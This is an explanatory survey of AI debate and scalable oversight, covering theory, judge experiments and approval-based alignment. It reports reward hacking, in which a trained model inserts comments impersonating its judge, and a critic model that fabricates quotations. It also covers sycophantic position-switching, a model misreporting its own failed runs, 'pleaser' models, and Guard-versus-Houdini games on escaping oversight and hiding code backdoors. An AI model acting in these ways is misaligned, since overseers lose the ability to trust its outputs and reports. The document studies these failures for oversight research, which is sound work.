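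Chiesa and colleagues needed the conversion to answer a question about privacy. Suppose a company's AI system has designed a drug molecule, and a prospective partner wants to confirm that it passes certain laboratory tests without learning its structure. The partner can't run a test without submitting the structure, and if it runs none, the company could invent a molecule and its test results and otherwise behave exactly as an honest company would. Chiesa and colleagues turn this into a proof that, for some computations, any reliable check reveals the secret, even if the judge can work for as long as the computation takes. Debate doesn't help, because if both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge, and if only Alice knows it, the judge can play Bob's part and the proof for one machine applies.

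Their solution is to have the laboratory sign each result cryptographically. The AI system can then prove that it holds signed results that support its claim, without showing them. The check is quick and doesn't depend on an honest opponent or a stable argument. But the partner has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results, and the laboratory has to run every test. If the source is a human expert, the expert has to give and sign every judgement behind the claim, whereas in debate the machines predict most of those judgements and people make only a few.

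### True conclusions that hang on a single step

Rules that require stability also reject some true conclusions. If Alice correctly says that all 1,000 passages of a contract are sound, her claim has a sensitivity of 1,000, and she loses under a limit of 4. Raising the limit to 1,000 would save the judge no work, as with the single-prover method. Prover-estimator debate has the same problem, because a dishonest Bob can cast a little doubt on each of the 1,000 passages.

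*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defends this limitation on grounds of safety, because the rules can't tell a true argument of this kind from a false one. The researchers also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements. That distrust is reasonable for a review of the medical literature, but less so for a mathematical proof, where each step is either right or wrong.

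Alice needs only one stable argument, even if all the others she knows are fragile. For example, a programmer whose code is hard to check line by line can supply many overlapping tests, so the case for the code survives even if a few tests are poor. The researchers also suggest using Lean to check mathematical claims and debate to handle claims that rest on uncertain evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all the problems that matter would fall into one group or the other.

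Contracts fit neither group well. Deciding whether a passage is sound takes human judgement, but a single passage can be decisive, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If the whole argument is short enough to write down, doubly-efficient debate can still work, because Bob can read every passage and name a bad one. If it is too long and Alice can't find a stable argument, she will lose even when both debaters know she is right.

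## How well do people and models judge in experiments?

Under all these rules, the judge must still decide one last small claim, and most of the theorems assume the judge decides it correctly. Experiments can test that assumption, but researchers can count a judge's mistakes only if they know the right answers. Nearly all debate experiments therefore use questions with an answer key that the judge never sees.

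### The first debates

In the 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two programs that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to argue for different digits. Later experiments used reading comprehension, where the debaters can read and quote a long text and the judge must choose between two answers without reading the whole text.

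Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one- or two-turn arguments between people didn't significantly help human judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 as the debater. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

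| Experiment | Judge | Correct without a debate | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, six pixels (2018) | Neural network | 59.4% (random pixels) | 88.9% |
| Digits, four pixels (2018) | Neural network | 48.2% (random pixels) | 85.2% |
| Reading, Michael and colleagues | People | 74% (one debater alone) | 84% |
| Reading, Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% (no help) | 76% |
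| Reading, Khan and colleagues | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |

The 74 per cent comes from consultancy, a comparison in which a single debater argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions. Michael and colleagues had their consultants defend the wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the judges' errors to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out.

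Comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is if researchers assign the model's answers at random. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and the judge believes whatever it says. The judge is right 90 per cent of the time if the model argues for its own answers, but only half the time if a coin toss decides which of two answers it defends. Some later experiments therefore use open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend. The coin-toss version is still useful for testing what happens when a model tries to mislead the judge.

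In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. Debate made judges more accurate than answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were otherwise mixed. Some of the earlier gains probably came from debaters passing on evidence that the judge couldn't see. A debater can quote a hidden passage, but it can't do the same when its answer depends on reasoning that the judge can't follow.

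People find it hard to judge even one small step of an argument. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. They also cite a fact-checking study in which explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

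### Adding a critic when the judge can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested whether debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A strong model solved each problem and defended its solution, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In debate, the strong model also played a critic, who could agree or disagree. This was compared with open consultancy, which has no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one.

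The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge can get a high share of verdicts right by approving everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. The first combines the share of correct answers that the judge approves with the share of its approvals that are right. The second combines the same shares for incorrect answers and rejections. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves all 100, 70 per cent of its verdicts are right, but its macro-F1 is 41 per cent.

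| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

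The last two differences could easily be due to chance. In those pairs the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its presence seems to have made the judge less careful. When gpt-oss-20B gave a correct verdict as judge, it had worked through the problem itself 67 to 82 per cent of the time without a critic and 16 to 31 per cent of the time with one.

In the three successful pairs, the critic helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong answers the judge approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of right answers rejected hardly changed. For training, approving fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because a model whose wrong answers are approved learns to produce more like them.

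The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain, and judges who also read the rebuttals reached the same verdict at least 94 per cent of the time. The long exchanges that give debate its theoretical power added nothing to the gain here, perhaps because a judge can settle a dispute about a program or a puzzle with one good counterexample. The evidence is also thin, because there were only five pairs and a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3.

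### Training a model against its judge

During training, a model adjusts to whatever its judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes. Reward hacking happens when the model learns to earn approval without doing the task better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), from Google DeepMind, studied this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model's verdicts serve as the reward.

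The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the simple version, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution. The judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct, and her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique and received the remaining share. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

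Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in almost all of them by the 60 per cent mark. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with Bob and 72.6 per cent without him. Training on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap, although this was only two percentage points. More importantly, her accuracy with Bob stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so wouldn't know when to stop the version without Bob.

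Debate worked only with restrictions. In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers concluded that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words kept the game balanced, but it leaves Bob little room to explain a subtle error.

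Bob wasn't reliably honest even within the limit. He was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of the problem, because he was rewarded only for votes against Alice. The researchers also trained a separate Bob using the right answers. This Bob learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

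When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, Bob easily swayed it by making up quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem. When Alice could reply, her accuracy recovered nearly to the level she reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when the judge can't work out the answer itself, or when training has taught the critic to bluff. The researchers report that accuracy also rose in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

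### When the overseer falls behind

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was only somewhat weaker than the model it judged. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated what happens as that gap widens. Language models played four games between a Guard, who represents the overseer, and a Houdini, who tries to escape oversight. In the debate game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In Mafia, villagers try to find the enemy hidden among them. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a hidden malicious behaviour in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping.

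They rated each model's general ability and its skill at each role in Elo points, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 10 games out of 11. They then fitted curves that predict skill at each role from general ability. The table shows the Guard's predicted chance of success against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | Guard's chance of success |
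|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap grows. Debate appears to have by far the highest success rate, but at this gap the judge is right hardly more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. By contrast, a random player almost never wins the other games.

These figures already allow for help from intermediate models. The Guard can vet a slightly stronger model, use that model to vet a stronger one, and so on, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard beats a Houdini of equal general ability 10 times in 11, and extra ability helps both roles equally. The Guard then succeeds half the time against a Houdini 400 points stronger. With one intermediate model 200 points stronger than the Guard, each of the two steps succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. If a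 Guard and Houdini of equal ability each win half the time, the intermediate model lowers the chance of success from 9 per cent to 6.

Two results were encouraging for oversight. In the main debate test, more capable models were better judges but no more persuasive as debaters. In Backdoor Code, they were more likely to write working backdoors but no better at getting them past the Guard.

The games are a crude test because the models were instructed to deceive and had not been trained to do so. The measure of general ability came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore partly measures how well models win approval.

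### How much a wrong verdict costs

In the model of Lechner and colleagues, a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many more wrong answers. When the debaters cooperate, the number of wrong answers depends on d, the debate learning dimension. This is the largest number of wrong answers that any series of questions can force on the best debaters if they don't use randomness and the judge never gives a wrong verdict. If d is 10, these debaters make at most 10 mistakes, however many questions they answer.

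Suppose the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes, plus a term that grows only with the square root of k. For debate, Lechner and colleagues construct sets of possible judges for which every learner makes on the order of d × k mistakes. They also prove that a suitable randomised strategy makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average. With d = 10 and k = 100, the ordinary learner makes somewhat more than 100 mistakes. Debaters might make about 1,000 in bad cases, and the proof guarantees only that the average is at most 16,000.

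Debaters do worse because they never see the right answer, only the verdict on one exchange. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the right answer is the same for every question, and the debaters have to find out whether it is yes or no. Each question allows four exchanges. Three lead the judge to the right answer and one to the wrong answer, and the debaters cannot tell in advance which one that is. A verdict is therefore right three times in four, so debaters who keep count of the verdicts soon learn the answer. They make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions follow.

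Next, suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict in 100 of the first 300 debates whatever the debaters say. In the other 200, a quarter of the exchanges mislead the judge as before, which adds 50 wrong verdicts. Half of the 300 verdicts are then wrong, so the debaters can learn no more from them than from coin tosses. They can only guess, and they get 150 questions wrong on average, although only 100 of the wrong verdicts were the judge's own errors.

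Real errors might do less harm than these worst cases, but the mathematics experiment is a reason not to count on that, because training led Alice towards the judge's weak points.

### Judging work without an answer key

All the experiments so far that measured a judge's accuracy used tasks with answers that could be checked. The digits had labels, the reading questions had marked answers, the physics debates of 2020 used problems with known solutions, and programs could check the code, the puzzles and the mathematics. These tests can show that a judge is unreliable, because the researchers can see the errors. Good results are harder to carry over to outputs that nobody can check. If Alice had been writing research plans, for example, her developers would have seen only the rising reward.

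Expert judgement can substitute for an answer key, as in the olympiad study, where specialists marked every step of the proofs by hand. Researchers can then test whether a less expert judge, perhaps with a model's help, reaches the same verdicts. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its own staff.

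*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models met 65 per cent of the criteria. They did better on clearly defined work than on tasks that needed judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on the tested models' output length, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

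*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees in the November round. That standard comes from Epoch's staff, so this kind of test works only where some people can judge the work well.

Developers could have a model do the grading instead, but Zhang and colleagues note that models acting as judges favour answers they wrote themselves. A developer who used such a model to compare its work with better human work might reward the worse of the two. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more so. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens a piece of work as a client would and decides whether to accept it, but its *A Significant Increase in Digital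 Labor Automation* concludes that human judges remain necessary. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed.

But a model that prefers AI-written work isn't always wrong. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, and so did former journal editors who didn't know which were which. The editors' agreement makes it less likely that the AI judge was merely biased, but doesn't prove the reviews were right about the papers.

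Some questions have neither an answer key nor agreed experts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, held debates and consultancies on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They first recorded the position that each of four models took consistently across rewordings of a question. Each model then chose a side to defend before a judge whose persona conflicted with that position. The models tended to switch to the side the judge seemed likely to favour.

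The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and found the models more persuasive when they defended their original positions. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's original position as better, especially for clarity and relevance. There is no right answer, so we can't tell which assessment is the better guide.

Carro and colleagues could still fault the judge for favouring whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns, since speaking order has no bearing on which position is better. Researchers can look for inconsistencies like this without an answer key, but they would miss a judge who favoured the same wrong position in either order.

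## Where does human approval define an aligned output, and where does it not?

When a task has no answer key, developers may be tempted to define an aligned output as one the judge would approve of. This definition works only if it gives exactly one verdict on each output and that verdict tracks what the judge cares about. Tossing a coin once for each output and recording the result would meet the first requirement but not the second.

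### A person with a deadline

A real judge with ten minutes always gives a verdict if silence counts as rejection, but the same judge might approve a report on Monday and reject it on Friday. A definition based on approval therefore has to fix the conditions of judgment or average over many occasions, as Christiano's agent Arthur does when it maximises the expected rating from its overseer, Hugh.

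That verdict can still conflict with what the judge wants. Suppose Arthur sees that giving up his queen forces checkmate in twelve moves, while Hugh sees only a lost queen. Hugh rates the move badly, so the definition counts it as misaligned, although it would win the game, as Hugh wants. Christiano accepts that whichever of the two is weaker limits the decisions in this way.

Hugh's mistakes can do more than make him miss good moves, because Arthur chooses moves only by the rating he expects Hugh to give, not by his own opinion of them. Suppose Hugh mistakes one losing move in 20 for a brilliant one. In a position with 20 losing moves, the chance that at least one looks brilliant to him is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If one does, and Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings perfectly, Arthur will play a losing move unless a sound one looks just as good to Hugh.

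Christiano saw this problem and suggested applying approval to the steps of Arthur's thinking as well as to his moves. Hugh would not approve of searching for moves that Hugh overrates, so Arthur would not do this. Hugh must then be able to judge steps of reasoning, which may be harder than judging moves. The method also can't cover every step, because working out whether Hugh would approve of a step takes further steps, and if each of those needed approval too, Arthur could never begin. At the lowest level, Arthur therefore follows instructions and rules of thumb that somebody chose in advance.

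### A person who reflects for a very long time

The obvious way to improve on a hurried judge is to imagine the same person with far more time. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) precisely defines a goal based on this idea. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate way to control AI.

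His worry that long reflection changes a person's priorities applies especially here. The person might come to care less about the real world or conclude that they live in a simulation. They would still reach one verdict, but it might no longer reflect what they originally cared about.

Reflection might also never settle. Suppose a judge is considering whether a plan is fair, and every hour finds a new argument against their current view. They say yes after one hour, no after two, yes after three, and so on, without ever reaching a final verdict. If the definition stops the judge after 1,000 hours, the answer is no, but one more hour would have made it yes.

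A judge might also reach different verdicts depending on how they deliberate, for example on which of two persuasive books they read first. A comment in *distinctions when discussing utility functions* raises the possibility that different ways of deliberating lead to very different results and never converge.

Philosophers face the same difficulty with the view that people should value whatever an idealised version of themselves would value. *On the limits of idealized values* finds problems of circularity and indeterminacy in this view, and concludes that it probably can't provide an authoritative standard unless some strong assumptions about the world are true. For example, choosing whether the better informed, the more patient or the kinder version should count requires values, which the idealised version was supposed to supply. People can still treat what these versions would say as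 advice.

Christiano's alternative is to use the judgment an overseer would reach after a few hours' thought, with developers strengthening the overseer gradually. This relies on each overseer approving of the next. Small changes are easier to predict than large ones, and people can use the assistants they already have to examine each change. But Hugh may approve of a slightly wiser successor, who approves of another, and after a hundred such steps the overseer may be someone Hugh would have rejected at the start. Each overseer gives definite verdicts, but whether the last one still judges by what Hugh cared about depends on every step in between.

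### A debate between perfect players

If both debaters play perfectly, a debate always has a definite winner. Ernst Zermelo proved a theorem of this kind for chess in 1913. It covers games in which two players take turns, both see everything, nothing depends on chance, and play must end after a limited number of moves. If such a game can't end in a draw, one player can force a win.

The proof works backwards from the end of the debate. Suppose Alice argues that a plan is safe. She can open with test results or an expert's opinion, and Bob can reply by citing the cost or a past accident. The judge would decide the four possible debates as follows.

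| Alice opens with | Bob cites the cost | Bob cites the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Expert opinion | Alice wins | Alice wins |

Bob can beat the test results by citing the accident, but he has no winning reply to the expert's opinion, so Alice can force a win by opening with that opinion. In a longer debate, we apply the same reasoning from the last statement back to the first.

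The proof does not assume that the judge has good sense, so it would still hold if the judge always chose the debater who used more words. Perfect play therefore produces a winner with any judge, but the winner's answer tracks the truth only if the judge responds to the truth.

### Judges for whom no answer, or every answer, wins

Even when a debate has a definite winner, the answer it produces can depend on who speaks first. Lechner and colleagues state the condition that rules this out. In their model, Alice proposes an answer and argues for it, and Bob tries to refute her. Alice can defend an answer if she has arguments that lead the judge to it whatever Bob says. A judge is valid if, for every question, Alice can defend exactly one answer.

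Two toy judges show how this can fail. Alice and Bob each give one argument, either a or b, and the judge answers 1 or 0. The matching judge answers 1 if the arguments are the same and 0 otherwise. The one-sided judge ignores Bob and answers 1 if Alice gives a and 0 if she gives b.

| Alice's argument | Bob's argument | Matching judge | One-sided judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1 | 1 |
| a | b | 0 | 1 |
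| b | a | 0 | 0 |
| b | b | 1 | 0 |

With the matching judge, Alice can't defend either answer. If she proposes 1, Bob picks the other argument and the judge answers 0. If she proposes 0, Bob copies her argument and the judge answers 1. With the one-sided judge, she can defend either answer by picking the argument that goes with it.

Zermelo's theorem still holds for these games. The second speaker wins with the matching judge, and the first speaker wins with the one-sided judge. Suppose a definition fixes the roles so that Alice always speaks first and argues for 1. The verdict is then 0 with the matching judge and 1 with the one-sided judge. If Alice argued for 0 instead, both verdicts would be reversed. The definition gives exactly one verdict in each case, but that verdict depends on an arbitrary choice of roles.

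With two arguments each, Alice and Bob can have four different exchanges, and each can lead to 1 or 0, so there are 16 possible judges. Ten of these are valid. With four of the other six, Alice can defend neither answer, and with the last two she can defend both. The share of valid judges falls quickly as the number of arguments grows. If Alice and Bob each have ten arguments and a coin toss decides every verdict, the chance that Alice can't defend either answer is about 98 per cent, because Bob nearly always has a reply that works against whatever she argues. Real judges don't decide by coin toss, but a valid judge has to respond to the arguments consistently, and nobody can confirm this by trying every exchange, because a million possible arguments each would give a trillion exchanges for a single question.

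Even a valid judge may give false answers. A judge who answers 1 to every question, whatever anyone says, is valid, because 1 is always the only answer that Alice can defend. Lechner and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the answer that Alice can defend as the true one. This is reasonable in a study of how debaters learn, but a user of the approval-based definition needs to establish that the defensible answer is true.

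### Debates between machines that people can build

Nobody could work out perfect play in a debate of any useful length. With 20 statements of 100 words each and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible debates, and working backwards from the end would mean considering all of them. Machines may find shortcuts for some questions, but no buildable system can do so for every question that the theorems cover, for the reason given in the objection to optimal play. For the other questions, approval after a perfect debate is well defined, but nobody can find out the verdict.

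Irving and colleagues point out that limits on a model can also make a debate act like a game with hidden information, even though both sides see every statement. A debater that can't tell two situations apart has to treat them alike, like a card player who can't see the other hand. Zermelo's theorem doesn't cover such games, and the best strategy in them may be to choose at random. The same is true of debates in which both sides speak at the same moment. In front of the matching judge, each debater would then do best to toss a coin, and each answer would win half the time.

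With real debaters, approval can depend on whether anyone finds the flaw in an argument. In Barnes and Christiano's factoring example, a judge might approve Alice's false claim that a number has no factors in a certain range until somebody builds a better factoring program. If her opponent, Bob, finds the flaw in a false argument 30 per cent of the time, the judge approves it in 70 per cent of debates, and a majority vote over many debates would approve it almost every time.

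A better rule is to reject the argument if any debate exposes a flaw that the judge can confirm. The false argument then survives ten debates less than 3 per cent of the time. This rule depends on Bob having a reasonable chance of exposing a flaw in each debate. When he was looking for 8 mistakes among a million numbers, his chance was about 8 in a million, so the false total would survive 10,000 debates 92 per cent of the time.

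A definition based on such debates can still give exactly one verdict if it specifies the models, the rules and the number of debates. Marro and colleagues similarly define correctness relative to particular critics and a budget. But the verdict then depends partly on how good those critics are.

Training can also settle on the wrong answer even when the judge is valid. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and Alice has two possible arguments. One leads the judge to the right answer whatever Bob says, while the other leads the judge to accept whatever answer Bob gives. Alice doesn't know which is which. She starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes one or both only when the judge rules against her.

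One time in four, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the empty argument. If Bob agrees with her, the judge approves, so she has no reason to change and gives the wrong answer forever. Bob ought to object, but if training scores him by his worst-case losses, objecting doesn't help him, because in the worst case Alice always uses the decisive argument and he loses every debate whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the debates he could have won. Bob then objects every time, and Alice gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average before she finds the right answer and the decisive argument.

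### A person who consults copies of themselves

HCH is a proposed definition of good judgement in which an imagined human judge can put sub-questions to copies of the same judge. Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, called it his best way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he admitted that it had plenty of problems. The judge, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. By this definition, an output is aligned if Hugh would approve of it after using the machine as much as he liked.

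One commenter asked how the process ever ends. Suppose Hugh is asked whether a plan is safe, and he puts the same question to the machine and repeats its answer. The machine's copy of Hugh does the same, and so does that copy's copy. A computer that simulated the copies one by one would never finish, so it would never reach a verdict.

The result is different if HCH is treated as an equation, in which the machine's answer has to equal the answer Hugh gives after hearing it. If Hugh repeats whatever he hears, both "safe" and "unsafe" satisfy the equation. If he always says the opposite, neither does. In the discussion, Christiano accepted that HCH has a whole class of solutions, not a unique one, when the chain of questions has no end. He said people have to rule out any bad ones.

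One way to do this is to let Hugh ask the machine only questions that are smaller than his own. Each question could also come with a list of the questions above it, so that a copy can notice a loop and report that it made no progress. Another way is to fix the number of levels and have copies at the lowest level answer unaided. With 10 levels, and one day and 10 questions for each copy, about 1.1 billion copies do about three million years of work in total. If each copy's answer is fixed, HCH then gives exactly one verdict.

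It is much less certain whether that verdict is good. Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly go from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, but said most people weren't so optimistic. The commenter who had proposed these numbers replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

The same commenter worried about an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it passes it on. If one copy in a million happened to write such an answer, about 1,100 copies in the tree would, and it would almost certainly reach the top. This is a worst case, and perhaps no text has such power over a careful reader. But the copies are all the same person, with the same weaknesses, and a larger tree contains more chances for something to exploit them.

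The definition also depends on who Hugh is and how long each copy has to think. Christiano describes versions that people could build, using a prediction algorithm, a reinforcement learner or a betting market in place of the perfect copies, and these may give different verdicts. He thinks a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests, and he leaves open whether a prudent person could avoid this tradeoff.

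### Abstaining, or rejecting what nobody can check

One response is to apply the approval-based definition only to outputs the judge can check and give no verdict on the rest. Developers would then need a way to tell which outputs those are. With two possible answers, 0 and 1, they could run the debate twice, once with Alice speaking first for 1 and once with Alice speaking first for 0, and abstain if the verdict changes. Both toy judges fail this test. If the players are perfect, the test is exact, because the verdict stays the same only when Alice can defend exactly one answer.

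It is much weaker with real debaters. If nobody can find the flaw in an argument, the false answer may win both times. A judge who always answers 1 also passes.

The judge may abstain, but the AI system still has to do something, so developers may prefer to reject whatever they can't check. This rule always gives a verdict. Examples include accepting only programs with a proof that they stop, or only arguments that still hold despite a few errors. The rule works well when rejection is safe and plenty of good outputs are easy to check. Suppose, though, that an AI system predicts a dam will fail and recommends evacuating the town below, and nobody can check the prediction. Rejecting the recommendation means that people stay, but nobody can check that staying is safe either. The verdict then depends on which option counts as the default.

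People can also lose a lot by rejecting outputs they don't understand. Christiano describes an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse it. If they always refuse such proposals, they permanently give up many of the things that AI could do for them.

He also imagines a company that makes every decision by experimenting on numbers that are easy to measure. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, such as the quality of its code and the goodwill of its customers. People who approve only what they can check may have the same problem, and others who use AI with fewer scruples could overtake them.

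### Asking which answer is better

Sometimes a judge gives no verdict because the question is badly posed. Barnes and Christiano give the example "The King of France is bald." There is no King of France, and people disagree about whether that makes the claim false or neither true nor false. They solve this by having the judge decide which of two answers is better. "France has no king" is a better answer than "yes" or "no", so a debater who gives it wins without anyone having to settle what makes a sentence false.

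Comparison lets the judge reach a verdict in many more cases, but a weaker one, because the better of two answers can still be wrong. If both debaters make the same mistake or leave out the best option, the judge can only choose between the answers they gave.

A judge's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a judge compares three builders in pairs and prefers whichever is better on at least two of price, speed and quality. Ash is cheapest, then Brook, then Clay. Brook is fastest, then Clay, then Ash. Clay does the best work, then Ash, then Brook. Ash beats Brook on price and quality, Brook beats Clay on price and speed, and Clay beats Ash on speed and quality. Whichever builder Alice names, Bob can name one the judge prefers, so she can't defend any answer.

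The debate about the best holiday destination, in which Bob wins by naming somewhere better, works only if the judge can rank the destinations consistently, as Irving and colleagues assume. A judge comparing builders can avoid circular preferences by giving each one a single score, but must first decide how much money and how many weeks better quality is worth.

### Asking the AI system what it expects to happen

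The last response is to give the judge more information. Barnes and Christiano propose that if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also tell people what those are. They are concerned with harm that the model foresees and knows people wouldn't like, rather than harm from its mistakes. If the judge knew what the model knows, they would reject the plan, and their approval would reflect what they care about.

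This requires a way to train a model to report what it knows, including things that nobody can check. Christiano calls such information inaccessible. Information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also gets that information right. What Alice will say tomorrow is accessible, because people can wait and see, but what she is thinking may not be. People can check what a bank statement says more easily than how much money they really have. They can also tell more easily whether an argument convinces them than whether it is correct, and approval measures only whether it convinces them.

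Suppose a model predicts Alice's behaviour very well, and so probably has some internal picture of her state of mind. Developers train it to answer the question "Is Alice happy?" They hope for an honest reporter, which puts that internal picture into words. They might get a pleaser, which gives the answer it predicts the person grading it would most like.

Suppose graders can check the answers to 900 of 1,000 questions. On the other 100, they reward whichever answer seems most plausible to them, and they are mistaken about 10. An honest reporter, which answers every question truthfully, loses marks on those 10 and scores 990. A pleaser, which gives whatever answer the graders will approve, scores 1,000. Approval therefore favours the pleaser, and people can't detect the difference from the questions they can check, because both models answer all 900 correctly.

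A model that tells graders what they will approve may also be simpler than one that reports honestly. It only has to predict which answer the graders would approve, and it is already good at predicting people. The honest model needs extra machinery to translate its internal representations into words. A weak model that can't predict its graders would be bad at pleasing them, so the problem grows as models become more capable.

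Christiano considers several ways to favour honesty. A pleaser has to work out the truth and then decide what to say, so honesty might take less computation. Developers might learn to tell an honest model from a pleaser by looking inside it, or use an earlier version of the model to check a later one. Two models that can't confer might find the truth the easiest answer to agree on, but he thinks this idea is unlikely to work. One difficulty is that two pleasers with the same beliefs about their graders would also agree.

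He saw no obvious way forward, but he thought there were enough ideas to make the problem worth working on. He also expects that amplification and debate will eventually run into knowledge they can't bring out, so he doubts either will be enough without something else.

Even a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that everything the judge saw was trustworthy. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can still choose which correct claims to present and how to frame them.

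### Which outputs the definition suits

| Kind of output | Method of checking | Does approval give exactly one verdict? | Does the verdict track the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factorisation, or a formal proof of a theorem the judge understands | A program checks a certificate | Yes | Yes |
| A chess move or a short report | A person decides by a deadline | Yes, if silence counts as rejection | Only as far as the person can see |
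| The result of a long computation | Debate with perfect play | Yes | Yes, but on large cases nobody may be able to play perfectly |
| A conclusion that survives a few errors | Debate with weighted random checks | Yes, with high probability after enough debates | Yes, if the human judgements it rests on are right |
| A long argument that one hidden flaw would ruin | Debate between limited machines | Only for specified machines and a specified number of debates | Only if one of the machines can find the flaw |
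| An answer that wins or loses according to who speaks first | Any debate | No, unless the rules fix who speaks first | No |
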